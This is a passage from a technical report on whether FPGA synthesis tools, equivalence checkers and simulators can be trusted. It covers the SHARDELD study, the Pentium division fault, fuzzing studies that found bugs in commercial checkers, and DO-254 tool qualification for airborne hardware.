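The SHARDELD study contains the strongest evidence against the FAA report's optimistic assessment. IOxOS Technologies, which develops airborne electronics, carried out the study and drew its list of technical problems mainly from consulting aircraft and equipment makers. The synthesis tools were Quartus II, Xilinx's XST and Synplify, and the place-and-route tools were Quartus II, Xilinx's ISE and Actel's Libero.

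| Step | Reported problem | Severity | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Wrong netlist for a ready-made function | High | Simulate the netlist |
| Synthesis | Wrong circuit for signal-processing blocks | High | Name the chip's block directly in the HDL |
| Synthesis | Wrong "safe" coding of a state machine | High | Code the states by hand |
| Synthesis | Wrong settings for a clock generator | High | Simulate the netlist |
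| Synthesis | Tool removed counters declared as integers | High | Use another data type |
| Place and route | Memory built from logic cells instead of memory blocks | Medium | Name the memory block directly in the HDL |
| Place and route | Wrong layout of signal-processing blocks | High | Name the chip's block directly in the HDL |
| Place and route | Behaviour did not match the model library | High | Vendor updated the library |
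| Place and route | Design and timing libraries disagreed | High | Vendor updated the library |

Several of these are the kind of error that the FAA study's engineers had almost never seen. The last two are the most convincing, because a vendor that corrects its library has in effect admitted the fault. Others could be misunderstandings. A synthesis tool may legitimately remove a counter if nothing in the design uses its value, and building a memory from logic cells wastes space but doesn't necessarily change what the circuit does.

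EASA published the study without endorsing it. The list gives no product names, tool releases or number of cases, and it mentions no error that reached an aircraft in service. The companies evidently caught these errors at some point, since they reported them. Their most common check on synthesis was simulating the netlist, and their most common check on place and route was testing the programmed chip.

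Fischler and colleagues do not cite SHARDELD, although they reviewed the European agency's guidance. If they had used it, they could hardly have rated a wrong netlist as something nobody had heard of. The two studies also consulted different people about tools of different ages, and the tools may have improved in between.

### The Pentium division fault

The best-known chip error that a company has attributed to software is in Intel's Pentium processor. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that three Pentium computers gave a wrong result for 1 divided by 824,633,702,441, while older computers gave the right one. Intel eventually agreed to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million. Intel said that a script had left five entries out of a table when loading it into the design. If so, the cause was a tool bug, though in a small script that Intel had written for that task.

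Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, tested that explanation by reading the table from the chip under a microscope. The Pentium divides by a kind of long division in base four. At each step it looks up the next digit *q* of the answer, which can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. If *p* is what remains to be divided and *d* is the divisor, the next remainder is

4 × (*p* − *q* × *d*).

The method works as long as *p*/*d* stays between −8/3 and 8/3. Suppose *p*/*d* is 2.5. The correct digit is 2, which gives a new ratio of 4 × (2.5 − 2) = 2. A missing table entry reads as 0, which gives 4 × (2.5 − 0) = 10, far outside the permitted range, and no later digit can return the ratio to that range.

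To save time, the Pentium adds only the leading bits of the remainder before it looks up a digit, so it sometimes reads the entry one row too low. The designers had to shift some of the table's boundaries down by one-eighth to allow for this, but Shirriff found that Intel had also shifted the uppermost boundary, which should have stayed where it was. This removed 16 entries. Five of the missing entries cause the errors, and the other 11 have no effect.

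The missing entries follow the wrongly shifted line across the whole table, which would be unlikely if a script had dropped them by accident. Shirriff suspects that Intel's "script" was the program that calculated the table, and that the mistake was in its mathematics. Robert Colwell, who led the design of a later Intel processor, gave a third account, in which engineers relied on a faulty proof to shrink an older table. Shirriff rejects this because the earlier processor used a different method of division and had no such table.

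Intel used a logic-optimisation program, Espresso, to help pack the table's 2,048 entries into 112 rows of circuitry. Shirriff's analysis contains no evidence that Espresso made an error. It appears to have translated a wrong table correctly, so the Pentium flaw is a poor example of a synthesis bug. The circuit would probably have passed an equivalence check against the table.

The case does show how tests can miss a deterministic error. Only about one in 9 billion random divisions goes wrong, and the error is usually in the ninth or tenth decimal digit. Intel estimated that a typical user would meet it once in 27,000 years, which implies about 900 divisions a day. A controller performing 1,000 divisions a second on similarly varied numbers would meet it, on average, about once every 104 days.

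IBM calculated that customers could see an error every few days and suspended sales of its Pentium computers. Shirriff considers IBM's examples contrived and mostly sides with Intel. But Gwennap, who covered the dispute for *Microprocessor Report*, noted that simple arithmetic in a common spreadsheet program could reproduce the error. The estimates differ so widely because the risk depends on which numbers a user divides, just as the risk from a mis-synthesized circuit depends on its inputs.

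### Logic failures in spacecraft

Faulty digital logic has caused spacecraft failures, but most of the known cases came from designers' mistakes rather than tool bugs. Katz, Barto and Erickson, in *Logic Design Pathology and Space Flight Electronics*, attribute the loss of NASA's WIRE mission in 1999 to a design error. WIRE was an infrared telescope cooled by frozen hydrogen. When its control electronics powered up, they briefly sent false signals that released the telescope's cover too early, and the hydrogen boiled away. The designers had not allowed for how an FPGA and its clock behave just after power-up, so even a bug-free synthesis tool would have produced the same faulty circuit.

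Many of the failures that Katz and colleagues describe are even simpler. Some Actel FPGAs had a test pin that engineers had to ground before flight. Engineers on several projects left it unconnected, and the chips sometimes stopped working and drew a large current. Another engineer deliberately held the pin high because he was testing his board. The board worked for months, then failed when he changed the power supply, and finding the cause took several weeks.

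One of these hazards did involve design software. The state of two other Actel pins may depend on the software's version, so Katz and colleagues advise engineers to connect both to ground through a resistor. Even if the software has no bugs, a team that recompiles an unchanged design with a newer release could get a chip that behaves differently on the same board.

Katz and colleagues also report that design errors accounted for about a quarter of failures in space between 1962 and 1988. That figure does not separate errors caused by tools from other design errors, and most of the period came before logic synthesis was widely used. Such statistics could show how often tools were at fault only if investigators had compared each faulty circuit with its source code.

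### Why so few cases are public

A tool error becomes public only if someone notices the fault, traces it to the tool and publishes the finding. Engineers probably notice many faults that they never trace to the tool. If rewriting a line of VHDL makes a problem disappear, a team with a deadline has little reason to spend another week checking whether the original line was correct.

Vendors' public lists of known bugs are incomplete. Fischler and colleagues found entries for some of the defects engineers had described to them, but no public entry for a defect that was still open. They inferred that vendors disclose a problem only when they can also announce a solution. Altera, for example, recorded most bugs in an internal database, and in one case its correction appeared three months after the bug was reported. Its support staff did not hide the database's contents from engineers who asked,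 but a team that had not noticed a problem would not have known to ask. Fischler and colleagues want vendors to publish every defect as soon as they confirm it.

Intel similarly found the Pentium's division error in its own tests by May 1994 and corrected the design without telling customers. The public learned of the error only because Nicely checked his results on older computers and, when Intel's support line dismissed him, wrote to about a dozen magazines and individuals. A hospital cannot check an infusion pump this way because it has no older chip with the same function for comparison.

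A rough calculation shows how much under-reporting matters. Suppose a group of engineers knows of no tool errors in 100 projects they have worked on. If they would have recognised every error, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of projects contain one. If they would have recognised only one in five, the limit rises to about 15%. Nobody has measured what share of tool errors engineers recognise. The NASA Office of Logic Design went further and told reviewers that the quality of a synthesis tool "is unknowable".

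The absence of known accidents is better evidence than the absence of published defects. Companies can keep a project's faults to themselves, but outsiders normally investigate a plane crash or a lost spacecraft. If tool bugs often caused disasters, at least one would probably have come to light by now. But one disaster in several decades could easily have gone unnoticed, especially in medical or industrial equipment, where a malfunction may injure one person and lead only to the device being replaced.

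Some tool errors are much harder to trace. A wrong netlist gives the same wrong output whenever the same inputs and stored values recur, so investigators with good recordings may be able to reproduce the fault. But a layout that narrowly misses a timing requirement may fail on only one chip in a hundred, and only when that chip is hot. This looks like a random hardware failure to an investigator, and the usual response is to replace the chip with another that has the same layout.

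## How is a tool's output checked, and can the checkers be wrong?

Engineers can check each netlist a synthesis tool produces, so a project does not have to rely on the tool's track record. The most thorough check is a proof that the netlist behaves the same as its source design for every input. But another program has to produce that proof, and researchers have made commercial checkers approve incorrect circuits.

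### How equivalence checking works

An equivalence checker feeds the same inputs to both circuits and joins each pair of corresponding outputs with an exclusive-or (XOR) gate, which outputs 1 only when its two inputs differ. It then uses a SAT solver to search for an input that makes any XOR gate output 1. If such an input exists, the circuits behave differently on it, and if none exists, they are equivalent (*The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, 2026).

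In the heater cut-off, the source checks whether the reading is above 191, while the netlist computes r9 OR r8 OR (r7 AND r6). If the netlist's output is 1, then either r9 or r8 is 1, which makes the reading at least 256, or r7 and r6 are both 1, which makes it at least 192. The source's condition is true in both cases. If the netlist's output is 0, then r9 and r8 are both 0, and so is at least one of r7 and r6. The reading is then at most 191, and the source's condition is false. The two outputs therefore match for every reading, and the proof took two steps instead of 1,024 tests.

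With the wrongly widened limit of 959, the netlist would compute r9 AND r8 AND r7 AND r6, because only numbers above 959 have 1s in all four top bits. The solver would then look for a reading that makes this formula true:

(r9 OR r8 OR (r7 AND r6)) XOR (r9 AND r8 AND r7 AND r6)

When r9 is 1 and every other bit is 0, the reading is 512. At that reading, the source cuts the power but the netlist leaves it on. The engineer can confirm the error with one simulation.

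A solver's answer of "no solution" is harder to confirm than a solution, so some solvers log their reasoning so that a separate, simpler program can check it. But the resulting proof covers only the formulas the solver received. If the tool that translated the Verilog into those formulas misread it, the proof may be valid but apply to the wrong circuit.

The checker also needs a correct description of each gate. In an example from *EquivFusion* (2026), Yosys turns a design into a netlist of simple gates, and the checker reads it along with a second file defining what each gate does. Aircraft and equipment makers reported vendor libraries that did not match the chip, according to the SHARDELD study. With such a library, even a flawless proof would not hold for the hardware.

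### Combinational and sequential checking

The cut-off also contains a register, *trip*, so its output depends on earlier readings. A combinational checker handles this by pairing each register in the source with one in the netlist. It then proves that if all the pairs hold equal values now, they will hold equal values after the next clock tick. If they also start out equal, they always stay equal, so the checker only has to analyze a single tick.

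This makes combinational checking fast enough for very large designs. Feng, Gutierrez and colleagues explain in *Using Model Checking to Prove Constraints of Combinational Equivalence Checking* that AMD used it for its processors, which were too big for the alternative. AMD's design rules ensured that every register in the source had exactly one counterpart in the gates.

The weakness of a combinational checker is that it treats every combination of bits in a register as possible. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a two-bit input sets a four-bit register *B* to 1, 2, 4 or 8, so *B* is one-hot, meaning that exactly one bit is 1. The source outputs *B* if it has one of those four values and 1111 otherwise. The netlist leaves out the 1111 case and connects *B* directly to the output.

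The two circuits differ for 11 of the 16 possible values of *B*. For example, when *B* is 1011, the source outputs 1111 and the netlist outputs 1011. In normal operation *B* never takes any of those 11 values, so the netlist is a correct translation, but the combinational checker still reports a difference.

A sequential checker avoids this false alarm by analysing how both circuits move from one state to the next. It can determine that *B* only ever holds four values and that the outputs agree for all four. This analysis is much harder, so the solver slows down much sooner as designs grow.

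Engineers who use a combinational checker can instead give it a constraint, such as "exactly one bit of *B* is 1", so that it ignores all other values. Feng and colleagues warn that a wrong constraint can hide a broken circuit. Suppose the netlist outputs the inverse of *B*, which is wrong for all four real values, and the engineer mistakenly tells the checker that *B* is always 0000. The source and the netlist both output 1111 for that value, so the checker reports that they are equivalent, even though *B* is never 0000 in the real circuit.

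AMD therefore used a separate program, from a different vendor, to prove some constraints, and relied on simulating the source for others. The proofs started from a state recorded during a simulation. If engineers recorded that state too late, the proof could miss a violation that happens only soon after power-up, so even a bug-free checker could approve a wrong netlist.

### What defeats the proof on FPGAs

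FPGA tools often shorten the slowest path through the logic by moving registers, a step called retiming. For example, a design might store two signals in registers and then combine them in an AND gate. The tool can put the gate first and store only its result. The output is the same at every clock tick, but two registers have become one, so a combinational checker can't match the registers in the two versions. The tool also has to give the new register the right starting value. If the gate were a NAND and both original registers started at 0, the new register would have to start at 1.

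Zhang and colleagues note that after extensive restructuring, a checker may report false differences unless it gets additional information, and that it may never finish on a large design with many registers. The obvious source of this information is the synthesis tool, which can report which registers it moved. The checker can safely use these hints if it proves each one first, but if it accepts them without proof, its result depends on the tool it is meant to check.

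Multipliers are also difficult because checkers usually divide a large proof into many small ones, and this works poorly when two multipliers add up their intermediate results in a different order. *ReVEAL* (2025) describes SAT sweeping, in which the checker first simulates both circuits to find internal signals that always seem to agree. It then proves these pairs equal, starting near the inputs, and merges them, so that little remains to prove at the outputs. Two multipliers that add in a different order have few internal signals in common, so the checker finds few pairs to merge. Trying every input is impractical too, because a 32-bit multiplier has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs.

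ReVEAL avoids this problem by inferring how the multiplier in the netlist is built and picking a verified multiplier with the same structure from a library. The solver then only has to compare two similar circuits. A wrong guess about the structure may waste time but cannot cause a false pass, because the solver still has to prove the two multipliers equal. On an FPGA, however, the tool often assigns multiplication to dedicated blocks, so the checker needs an accurate model of the vendor's block.

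A checker cannot always read the whole design, because vendors encrypt some of their ready-made circuits. Encryption of basic elements was one reason Cosgrove and colleagues could not test Quartus with FUZNET. When a checker cannot read a block, it can prove only that the two circuits it compares send the block the same signals. The proof then relies on the block working identically in both, and an error inside the block goes undetected. This gap is serious because the engineers interviewed for the FAA trusted ready-made blocks less than almost anything else.

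Teams can make a design easier to check by restricting the synthesis tool. Semiconductor Engineering's *The Case For FPGA Equivalence Checking* describes a data-centre company that made its tool preserve the boundaries between modules, so that engineers could check one module at a time and treat those that passed as black boxes. The tool could no longer optimise across the boundaries, which probably made the design somewhat slower or larger. That trade-off seems reasonable for a safety function.

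### Simulation, a second tool and the chip itself

Where a proof is impossible, engineers can simulate the source and the netlist with the same inputs and compare the outputs. This gate-level simulation does not need matching registers, and it can include the delays of gates and wires, but it tests only the chosen inputs. Saravanan and colleagues improved on purely random inputs by measuring which parts of the netlist's behaviour each input exercised, then varying the inputs that exercised something new.

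Random tests are unlikely to catch rare errors. If a circuit gives a wrong result for just one of the 2³² values of a 32-bit input, a million random tests have about a 0.02% chance of finding the error. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 13 billion tests.

The choice of test values can matter more than their number. Kubavat (2026), in *Translation Validation of SystemVerilog-to-SystemC RTL Conversion by Reading the Generated C++*, describes a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers and halves the sum. The source discards the carry, as the language requires, but a careless translation keeps it. For two inputs of 255, the source gives 127 and the translation 255. Evenly distributed random inputs would reveal the error quickly, since the sum exceeds 255 for 32,640 of the 65,536 possible pairs, or almost half. Kubavat is therefore too pessimistic about such inputs in writing that random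 tests could miss the error for a long time because both numbers have to be large. But a test bench that supplies only typical sensor readings of 20 to 100 would never reveal it, because the sum never exceeds 200.

A test on the finished device checks place and route, the bitstream and the circuit board as well as synthesis. It is also faster than simulation. A chip that accepts 100 million inputs a second could run through all 2³² values of a 32-bit input in 43 seconds, while a simulator that processes 10,000 a second would need five days. But the test equipment must compute the correct answers just as quickly, and with two 32-bit inputs a complete test would still take too long.

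Faults on a device are also hard to trace, because engineers can observe only a few internal signals. The data-centre company in the Semiconductor Engineering article first noticed a fault when testing a device in the lab. Simulation did not reveal the cause, and other methods failed for weeks. An equivalence check then traced it within hours to a bug in Vivado. The article promotes OneSpin's checker and neither names the Vivado release nor describes the bug, so it is weak evidence of how well the product works, though the sequence of events is plausible.

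Dual synthesis, one of the FAA study's recommendations, means translating the same source with two tools and comparing the netlists. If they aren't equivalent, at least one is wrong. Zhang and colleagues doubt that comparing tools is practical as the only method, because FPGA synthesis tools are so diverse. Proving two optimised netlists equivalent can also be harder than comparing either with the source, because each tool rearranges the logic differently. Dual synthesis also can't reveal place-and-route errors, because the chip's maker usually supplies the only tool for that step.

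### Errors in equivalence checkers

Companies rely heavily on equivalence checkers. In a blog post, Synopsys promised "100% confidence" from one of its products, and Siemens advertised that its checker could greatly reduce or even eliminate RTL simulation. In 2024, Pardalos, Donaldson and colleagues tested such claims in *Who checks the checkers?* by running a fuzzer called Equifuzz on three major commercial checkers that compare a C-like program with RTL. Licence terms prevented them from saying which results belong to which product.

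To test a checker, the researchers needed pairs of designs that they knew were equivalent. Equifuzz generates a random program in SystemC, an extension of C++ for describing hardware. The program takes no input, so it always returns the same number. Equifuzz runs it on an ordinary computer to find that number, then writes a trivial Verilog circuit that outputs it. The checker should report that the program and the circuit are equivalent.

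Any other answer points to a bug, but this method can directly reveal only false alarms and error messages, which are less dangerous than false proofs. The researchers found a simple way to turn a false alarm into a false proof. When a checker reports a difference, it also gives the value it calculated for the program's output. If a checker wrongly calculates 1 + 1 as 5, it will reject a circuit that outputs 2. Equifuzz's users then change the circuit's output to 5 and run the check again, and the checker reports that the wrong circuit is equivalent to the program.

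In one real case, a program extracted the only bit of a one-bit signed number whose value was −1. The extracted bit should count as a plain 1, and the program stored it in a format for fractions, where 1 is 0100 in hexadecimal. The checker treated the bit as −1, which is FF00 in that format, so it rejected the correct circuit and approved one that output FF00. Mistakes about signs and widths also caused many of the bugs that fuzzers found in synthesis tools.

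The researchers found 16 bugs in nine months:

| Checker | False proof, valid program | False proof, invalid program | False alarm only | Valid program rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Nine of the 16 bugs are unsoundness bugs. Three involve programs the checker should have rejected, for example because they call a nonexistent function. The other six are false proofs about valid code. The vendors of the first two checkers confirmed all 12 bugs found in them, including seven unsoundness bugs, but the third vendor had confirmed none by publication. Pardalos and colleagues write that they converted every false alarm into a false proof, but their results list one in checker 2 that they could not convert.

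After reduction, each bug needed two or three operations in combination, such as selecting a bit and then converting it to another type. Vendors' handwritten tests probably cover language features one at a time, which would explain why they missed these bugs. In one 24-hour run on checker 2, Equifuzz triggered 789 false alarms in 4,921 completed comparisons. Most must have been repeats of the same bugs, because the whole campaign found few in that checker.

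Donaldson (2026) reports in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that vendors have since confirmed and fixed the bugs. He argues that developers should treat such checkers as critical software, because a defect in one can undermine the guarantee it is supposed to give. In a footnote, however, he says he is "not fully sold" on how dangerous these bugs are.

A false proof does harm only if the circuit contains the same error as the checker. For example, a checker that calculates 1 + 1 as 5 will still reject a circuit that outputs 3. An unrelated design mistake would seldom match the checker's error so exactly.

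But an engineer can create the match by accident. Pardalos and colleagues point out that users who get an unexpected result usually blame their own code. An engineer who receives a false alarm about a correct circuit may therefore change the circuit to agree with the checker's counterexample and run the check again. It will then pass, even though the circuit is now wrong. The researchers used the same procedure deliberately to turn false alarms into false proofs. Simulating the counterexample before changing the circuit would prevent the engineer's mistake.

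### The checkers used after synthesis

The products in the Equifuzz study compare a C-like program with RTL. To check a netlist after synthesis, engineers use other products, such as Cadence's Conformal, Synopsys's Formality or OneSpin's EC-FPGA. One side of the comparison is easier for these tools to interpret, because a netlist is a plain list of elements and is harder to misread than C++. But they still have to interpret the Verilog or VHDL source, including its rules on widths and signs.

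No fuzzing study of these products appears to have been published. The nearest work concerns Jasper, Cadence's platform for proving properties of hardware designs, which can also compare two versions of a design. *Bottom-Up Generation of Verilog Designs for Testing EDA Tools* (Vieira, Gomes and colleagues, 2025) describes ChiGen, a fuzzer developed to test Jasper. ChiGen learns from thousands of real Verilog files how often each construct follows another, and generates designs with similar patterns. Its findings in Jasper are confidential. The paper lists 13 public issues in open-source tools, most of which are crashes and none of which is a wrong translation of valid code.

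Cadence engineers have also described how they test their own checker, Jasper. *Automatic Test Case Generation for Jasper App HDL Compiler* (Crepalde, Mafra and colleagues, 2025) presents two programs that generate random input for the part of Jasper that reads hardware languages. One writes valid designs with properties that Jasper should be able to prove, and the other produces random text. It is reassuring that a vendor does this, but customers cannot judge a checker's reliability without knowing how many bugs the tests found and how serious they were.

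The lack of evidence could mean that the netlist checkers are more reliable, because chip designers have used them routinely for decades, or that they contain similar bugs that nobody outside the vendors has looked for. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because the checkers in which Equifuzz found bugs were also major commercial products with extensive tests.

### Errors in simulators

Engineers use simulators to check both the source and the netlist, so simulator errors can affect either check. Solt and Razavi write in *Lost in Translation* (2025) that two incidents in their own research got them interested in such errors. In one, the open-source simulator Verilator gave a 0 where commercial simulators gave a 1. In the other, a fault in the floating-point unit of CVA6, an open-source processor, appeared only after Yosys had optimised the design.

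Solt and Razavi's fuzzer, TransFuzz, builds random circuits from many connected operators because tools usually optimise at that level. It avoids code whose result depends on the order of simultaneous events, and compares the outputs of several simulators. It found 31 new bugs in Icarus Verilog, Verilator, Yosys and CXXRTL, a simulator from the Yosys project. Twenty were translation bugs, in which the tool gave the circuit the wrong behaviour, and each of the four tools had at least one of these. According to the public summary of *Lost in Translation*, such tools make mistakes on code that goes beyond basic handwritten Verilog. This limits what the results mean for ordinary projects, but many projects now include code generated by other programs. Solt and Razavi also warn that an attacker could deliberately exploit translation bugs.

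Zheng, Qu and Lyu (2026), in *GI-RTL-Fuzz*, describe a more recent fuzzer that uses the language model GPT-4 to write test designs containing rarely used Verilog constructs. They ran the designs through Verilator, Icarus Verilog and ModelSim, an older release of a commercial simulator. They report 16 bugs and inconsistencies, 15 of them new. Eleven are in Verilator, three in Icarus Verilog and two in ModelSim.

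Most of these would not corrupt a simulation. Eight are errors in reading the language, such as accepting an expression that the standard forbids, and several others are missing warnings or checks. Some entries are near-duplicates that the researchers reported to the developers as a single issue. Three entries, all in Verilator, produce wrong results without a warning, and one of those was already known. In the clearest case, a block of code contains two lines:

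```
result = a + accum;
accum = b;
```

The first line should use the old value of *accum*, because the second line has not changed it yet. Verilator used the new value and computed *a* + *b*. The example is unusual because it appears in a kind of block meant for logic without memory, but a simulator should still run the lines in the order the designer wrote them.

Simulators can disagree without any of them being wrong. Zheng and colleagues describe a design in which two blocks write different values to the same register at the same clock tick. The standard does not specify the order of the writes, so either value is a correct result, and none of the three simulators issued a warning. A team could test such a design thoroughly in one simulator and still get a chip that behaves differently, even though every tool worked as specified. Running the source in a second simulator can reveal some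 of these ambiguities with little effort.

### When two tools make the same mistake

A second tool is little use as a check if it shares the first one's errors. The Verismith campaign had this problem with Yosys, which both synthesised the designs and prepared them for the equivalence check. Customers can't always tell when tools share code. Two products from different companies may contain the same parser, because one company can license it from another.

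Kubavat describes how such dependence arises. He wrote svcc, a program that converts SystemVerilog designs into SystemC, and an equivalence check for its output. The check reported every design in his test suite as equivalent. When he later compiled and ran the generated code, he found that two of them were wrong.

The averaging circuit was one of them. SystemVerilog computes an 8-bit sum in eight bits and drops the carry, while C++ uses more bits and keeps it. Kubavat's check applied SystemVerilog's rules to the generated C++. The code looked correct under those rules, so no solver could have found the error. An engineer used to SystemVerilog would make the same mistake when reading the C++.

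Kubavat then rewrote the check so that it applied the rules of C++ and derived the reference circuit without the converter's code. He tested it by altering the generated code in hundreds of places. In 17 cases the altered code compiled and gave wrong results in simulation, and the new check accepted none of them. However, he altered only widths and signs, and he had designed the check to catch errors in those.

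The new check and the converter still used the same program to read SystemVerilog. That program had three bugs that changed the meaning of a design. The proofs could not reveal them because both sides of each comparison contained the same misreading. Kubavat found the bugs by running about 1,200 modules from open-source projects in Verilator, which reads the language with its own code, and comparing the results. This also exposed two bugs in Verilator. Kubavat's tools are one person's work and convert designs for simulation, not manufacture, but a synthesis tool and its checker can also share the code that reads a design.

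Teams that share no code may still interpret a hardware language the same way. *The Simulation Semantics of Synthesisable Verilog* (Lööw, 2025) shows that the Verilog standard contradicts itself. One passage guarantees that certain delayed assignments take effect in the order the simulator executed them. Another guarantees this only for assignments to the same variable, and the standard's pseudocode guarantees neither.

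The standard also conflicts with the way engineers use the language. Suppose one block of code recalculates *c* = *a* + *b* whenever *a* or *b* changes, and another block sets *a* and then *b*. The standard allows a simulator to start the recalculation after *a* changes and pause it halfway. If *b* changes during the pause, the change does not trigger the first block again, so *c* keeps an outdated value. Lööw concludes that almost all real Verilog code would break if simulators paused blocks in this way.

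In practice, simulators hardly ever disagree. Lööw examined Icarus Verilog and four commercial simulators and found only minor exceptions. Their developers evidently share an understanding of Verilog that no document fully states. No current standard defines which parts of the language a synthesis tool must accept, because the earlier one has been withdrawn. When several tools agree, they may therefore all be following the same convention. That is usually what the designer wants, but where the language is unclear, their agreement is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems.

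Errors shared with the synthesis tool can make a checker much more likely to approve a wrong netlist. Suppose one netlist in 1,000 is wrong, and the checker misses 1% of errors for reasons unrelated to the tool. It would then approve a wrong netlist once in 100,000 designs. Now suppose one synthesis error in ten comes from a misreading that the checker shares. The checker would miss all of those and 1% of the rest, or 10.9% in total, and approve a wrong netlist about once in 9,200 designs. Eliminating the unrelated misses would only reduce that to once in 10,000.

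So a team gains most from a check that differs from the synthesis tool in both origin and method. A checker from another company helps, provided it has its own code for reading the source. Tests on the finished chip add more, but only if the expected results do not come from simulating the same HDL. For example, if the requirements state that the heater must switch off above 191, a tester can set the sensor input to 192 and measure the power without relying on any person's or tool's interpretation of the Verilog.

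## What do aviation and space authorities require?

Aviation authorities expect equipment makers to either check a tool's output independently or justify relying on the tool. European space standards require suppliers to verify the netlist after synthesis and again after layout, and NASA recommends similar checks. The documents that set out these expectations are not laws, but companies have reason to follow them because they need to get aircraft certified or win satellite contracts.

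### How binding is DO-254?

The main document in aviation is DO-254, *Design Assurance Guidance for Airborne Electronic Hardware*. RTCA, an American standards organisation, published it in April 2000, and its European counterpart EUROCAE published an equivalent text as ED-80. How much work DO-254 calls for depends on the hardware's design assurance level (DAL), which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety.

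The binding rules are the airworthiness regulations, and the authorities publish guidance on how a company can show that it meets them. The FAA's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (AC 20-152A, 2022) recognises DO-254 and adds further objectives. It offers "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of compliance and does not have the force of law. A company that uses it should follow all the applicable parts unless the FAA accepts a deviation.

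The European version, EASA's *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2020), is voluntary too, but EASA must approve any alternative as equally safe. A company may therefore use a method other than DO-254, but convincing EASA that it is equally safe would probably take more work than following the standard.

The FAA and EASA developed the guidance together, and their objectives for tools are the same. The FAA's version replaced a 2005 circular. EASA's online text still had the 2020 wording in July 2026.

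The guidance covers custom chips, including FPGAs and ASICs, at DAL A, B and C, with fewer objectives at C. A device counts as simple if tests and analyses can show that it works correctly under all foreseeable conditions. The heater cut-off, with its 4,096 cases, would probably qualify. Simple devices go through a lighter process with less documentation, but the objectives for tools still apply to them.

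Neither agency's guidance covers single-event effects, the faults that radiation causes. EASA usually addresses them in a separate document for each certification project. Unless that document or the project's own requirements covered the redundancy, an applicant could meet the tool objectives even if synthesis had merged the three copies of a TMR register.

### How a tool passes assessment

Section 11.4 of DO-254 divides tools into design tools, such as synthesisers, which can put errors into the hardware, and verification tools, such as simulators, which can fail to detect them. Assessing a tool means deciding how far the project may rely on it, while qualifying it means showing that it produces the expected output. According to Verification Academy's *How Do You Qualify Tools for DO-254*, a project has to assess every tool but qualify only some.

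The assessment follows a flow chart, which comes down to six steps:

1. Identify the tool.
2. State which design or verification process it supports, and what its limitations are.
3. If the project checks the tool's output independently, the assessment ends here.
4. If not, continue only for design tools at DAL A, B or C and verification tools at DAL A or B.
5. Consider whether the tool has a relevant history of use.
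6. If that history is not enough, fix the tool's release, set up a system for reporting problems with it, and qualify it.

DO-254 is stricter about design tools than verification tools, according to a summary by Siemens (2023). It asks for basic qualification of verification tools at DAL A and B and of design tools at DAL C. Design tools at DAL A and B need a more demanding design tool qualification. This difference makes sense because an error in a verification tool does harm only if the tool misses an error in the design.

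The FAA and EASA have clarified most of these steps. In the first step, the applicant should record the tool's release and the environment it needs. The environment can affect the tool's output. One designer got a wrong netlist after running a synthesis tool on a 32-bit operating system instead of a 64-bit one.

For independent assessment of a tool's output, the FAA expects the applicant to propose a way to confirm that the output is correct. The applicant must also show that the assessment covers enough of the output. The agencies do not prescribe a method. The applicant describes the proposed method in a certification plan and submits the plan to the authority.

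A project that checks a tool's output completely does not have to show that it has formally reviewed the tool's problem reports. This is reasonable because a check that catches every error will also catch those caused by known bugs. But few checks of a large design are complete, and reading a list of known bugs takes little effort and helps show what needs testing.

The agencies have tightened DO-254's treatment of tool history. The original text could suggest that a tool needs no further assessment once someone has used it before. The FAA now asks for data demonstrating "a relevant and credible tool history". For design tools, it also states that history "should not be used as a stand-alone means" of assessment and qualification. A good record may only fill particular gaps in other evidence. In its summary of the flow chart, Siemens still tells readers that documenting relevant history is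 enough, which the agencies no longer accept for design tools such as synthesisers.

The agencies allow applicants to qualify tools using DO-330, a standard for software tool qualification, along with DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. Together these define five qualification levels. A tool whose output becomes part of the most critical software needs level 1, which requires evidence about the tool's requirements, design, code and tests comparable to the evidence for the software itself. A tool that could miss an error but not introduce one normally needs level 5, for which the user mainly has to show that the tool does its intended job in the user's environment.

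By analogy, a synthesiser on a DAL A project would need level 1 and a simulator level 5. An equivalence checker might fall in between. For the two most critical classes of software, DO-178C raises a verification tool to level 4 if its results are used to justify skipping other checks. DO-254's flow chart doesn't make this distinction, although an unsoundness bug is most dangerous when a team has dropped other tests because of the checker's result.

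Applicants should also review the reports from synthesis and place and route to make sure that the tool "executed properly". This objective does little to catch mis-synthesis, which produces no error message. It is more useful for catching lost redundancy, since many synthesis reports list the registers that the tool merged or removed.

### A synthesiser and a simulator at DAL A

Suppose an FPGA limits how far an aircraft's rudder can move at high speed, and a failure could be catastrophic. The table shows what evidence the design team could offer for its two main tools. The methods of independent assessment come from EASA's SHARDELD study, which gives a contractor's view, not the agency's position.

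| Step | Synthesiser | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the tool | Release, operating system, chip library | Release, operating system, simulation library |
| State its purpose | Translates the RTL into a netlist | Runs tests on the RTL and later on the netlist |
| Independent assessment | Simulate the netlist and compare with the RTL, inspect critical parts, or prove equivalence | Run the same tests in a second simulator and compare the results |
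| Type and level | Design tool at DAL A, so continue if nothing checks its output | Verification tool at DAL A, so continue if nothing checks its output |
| Relevant history | Supporting evidence only | Can be enough, with data on relevant past use |
| Qualification | Design tool qualification | Basic qualification |

The team would almost certainly try to end the process at independent assessment, because Level 1 evidence for a commercial synthesiser would require the vendor's development records, which vendors rarely share.

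The strongest evidence for the synthesiser would be an equivalence report for the exact netlist that goes into place and route. The report should list the constraints the engineers gave the checker and explain every block the checker could not read. Inspection would concentrate on resets, state machines and any redundant logic.

But the equivalence checker is now a verification tool on a DAL A project, so it needs an assessment too. The team could simulate the netlist with its full set of tests, which might reveal an error that the checker missed. That would also reduce dependence on either tool, although a simulation covers only the inputs in the tests and so cannot confirm the whole proof.

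Simulators are similarly difficult to check. If two simulators agree on every test, an error in only one of them probably didn't affect the results, but both may be built on the same misreading of the language. The SHARDELD contractor also advises applicants to record what a simulator does not verify, such as timing under worst-case conditions, and which other method covers it.

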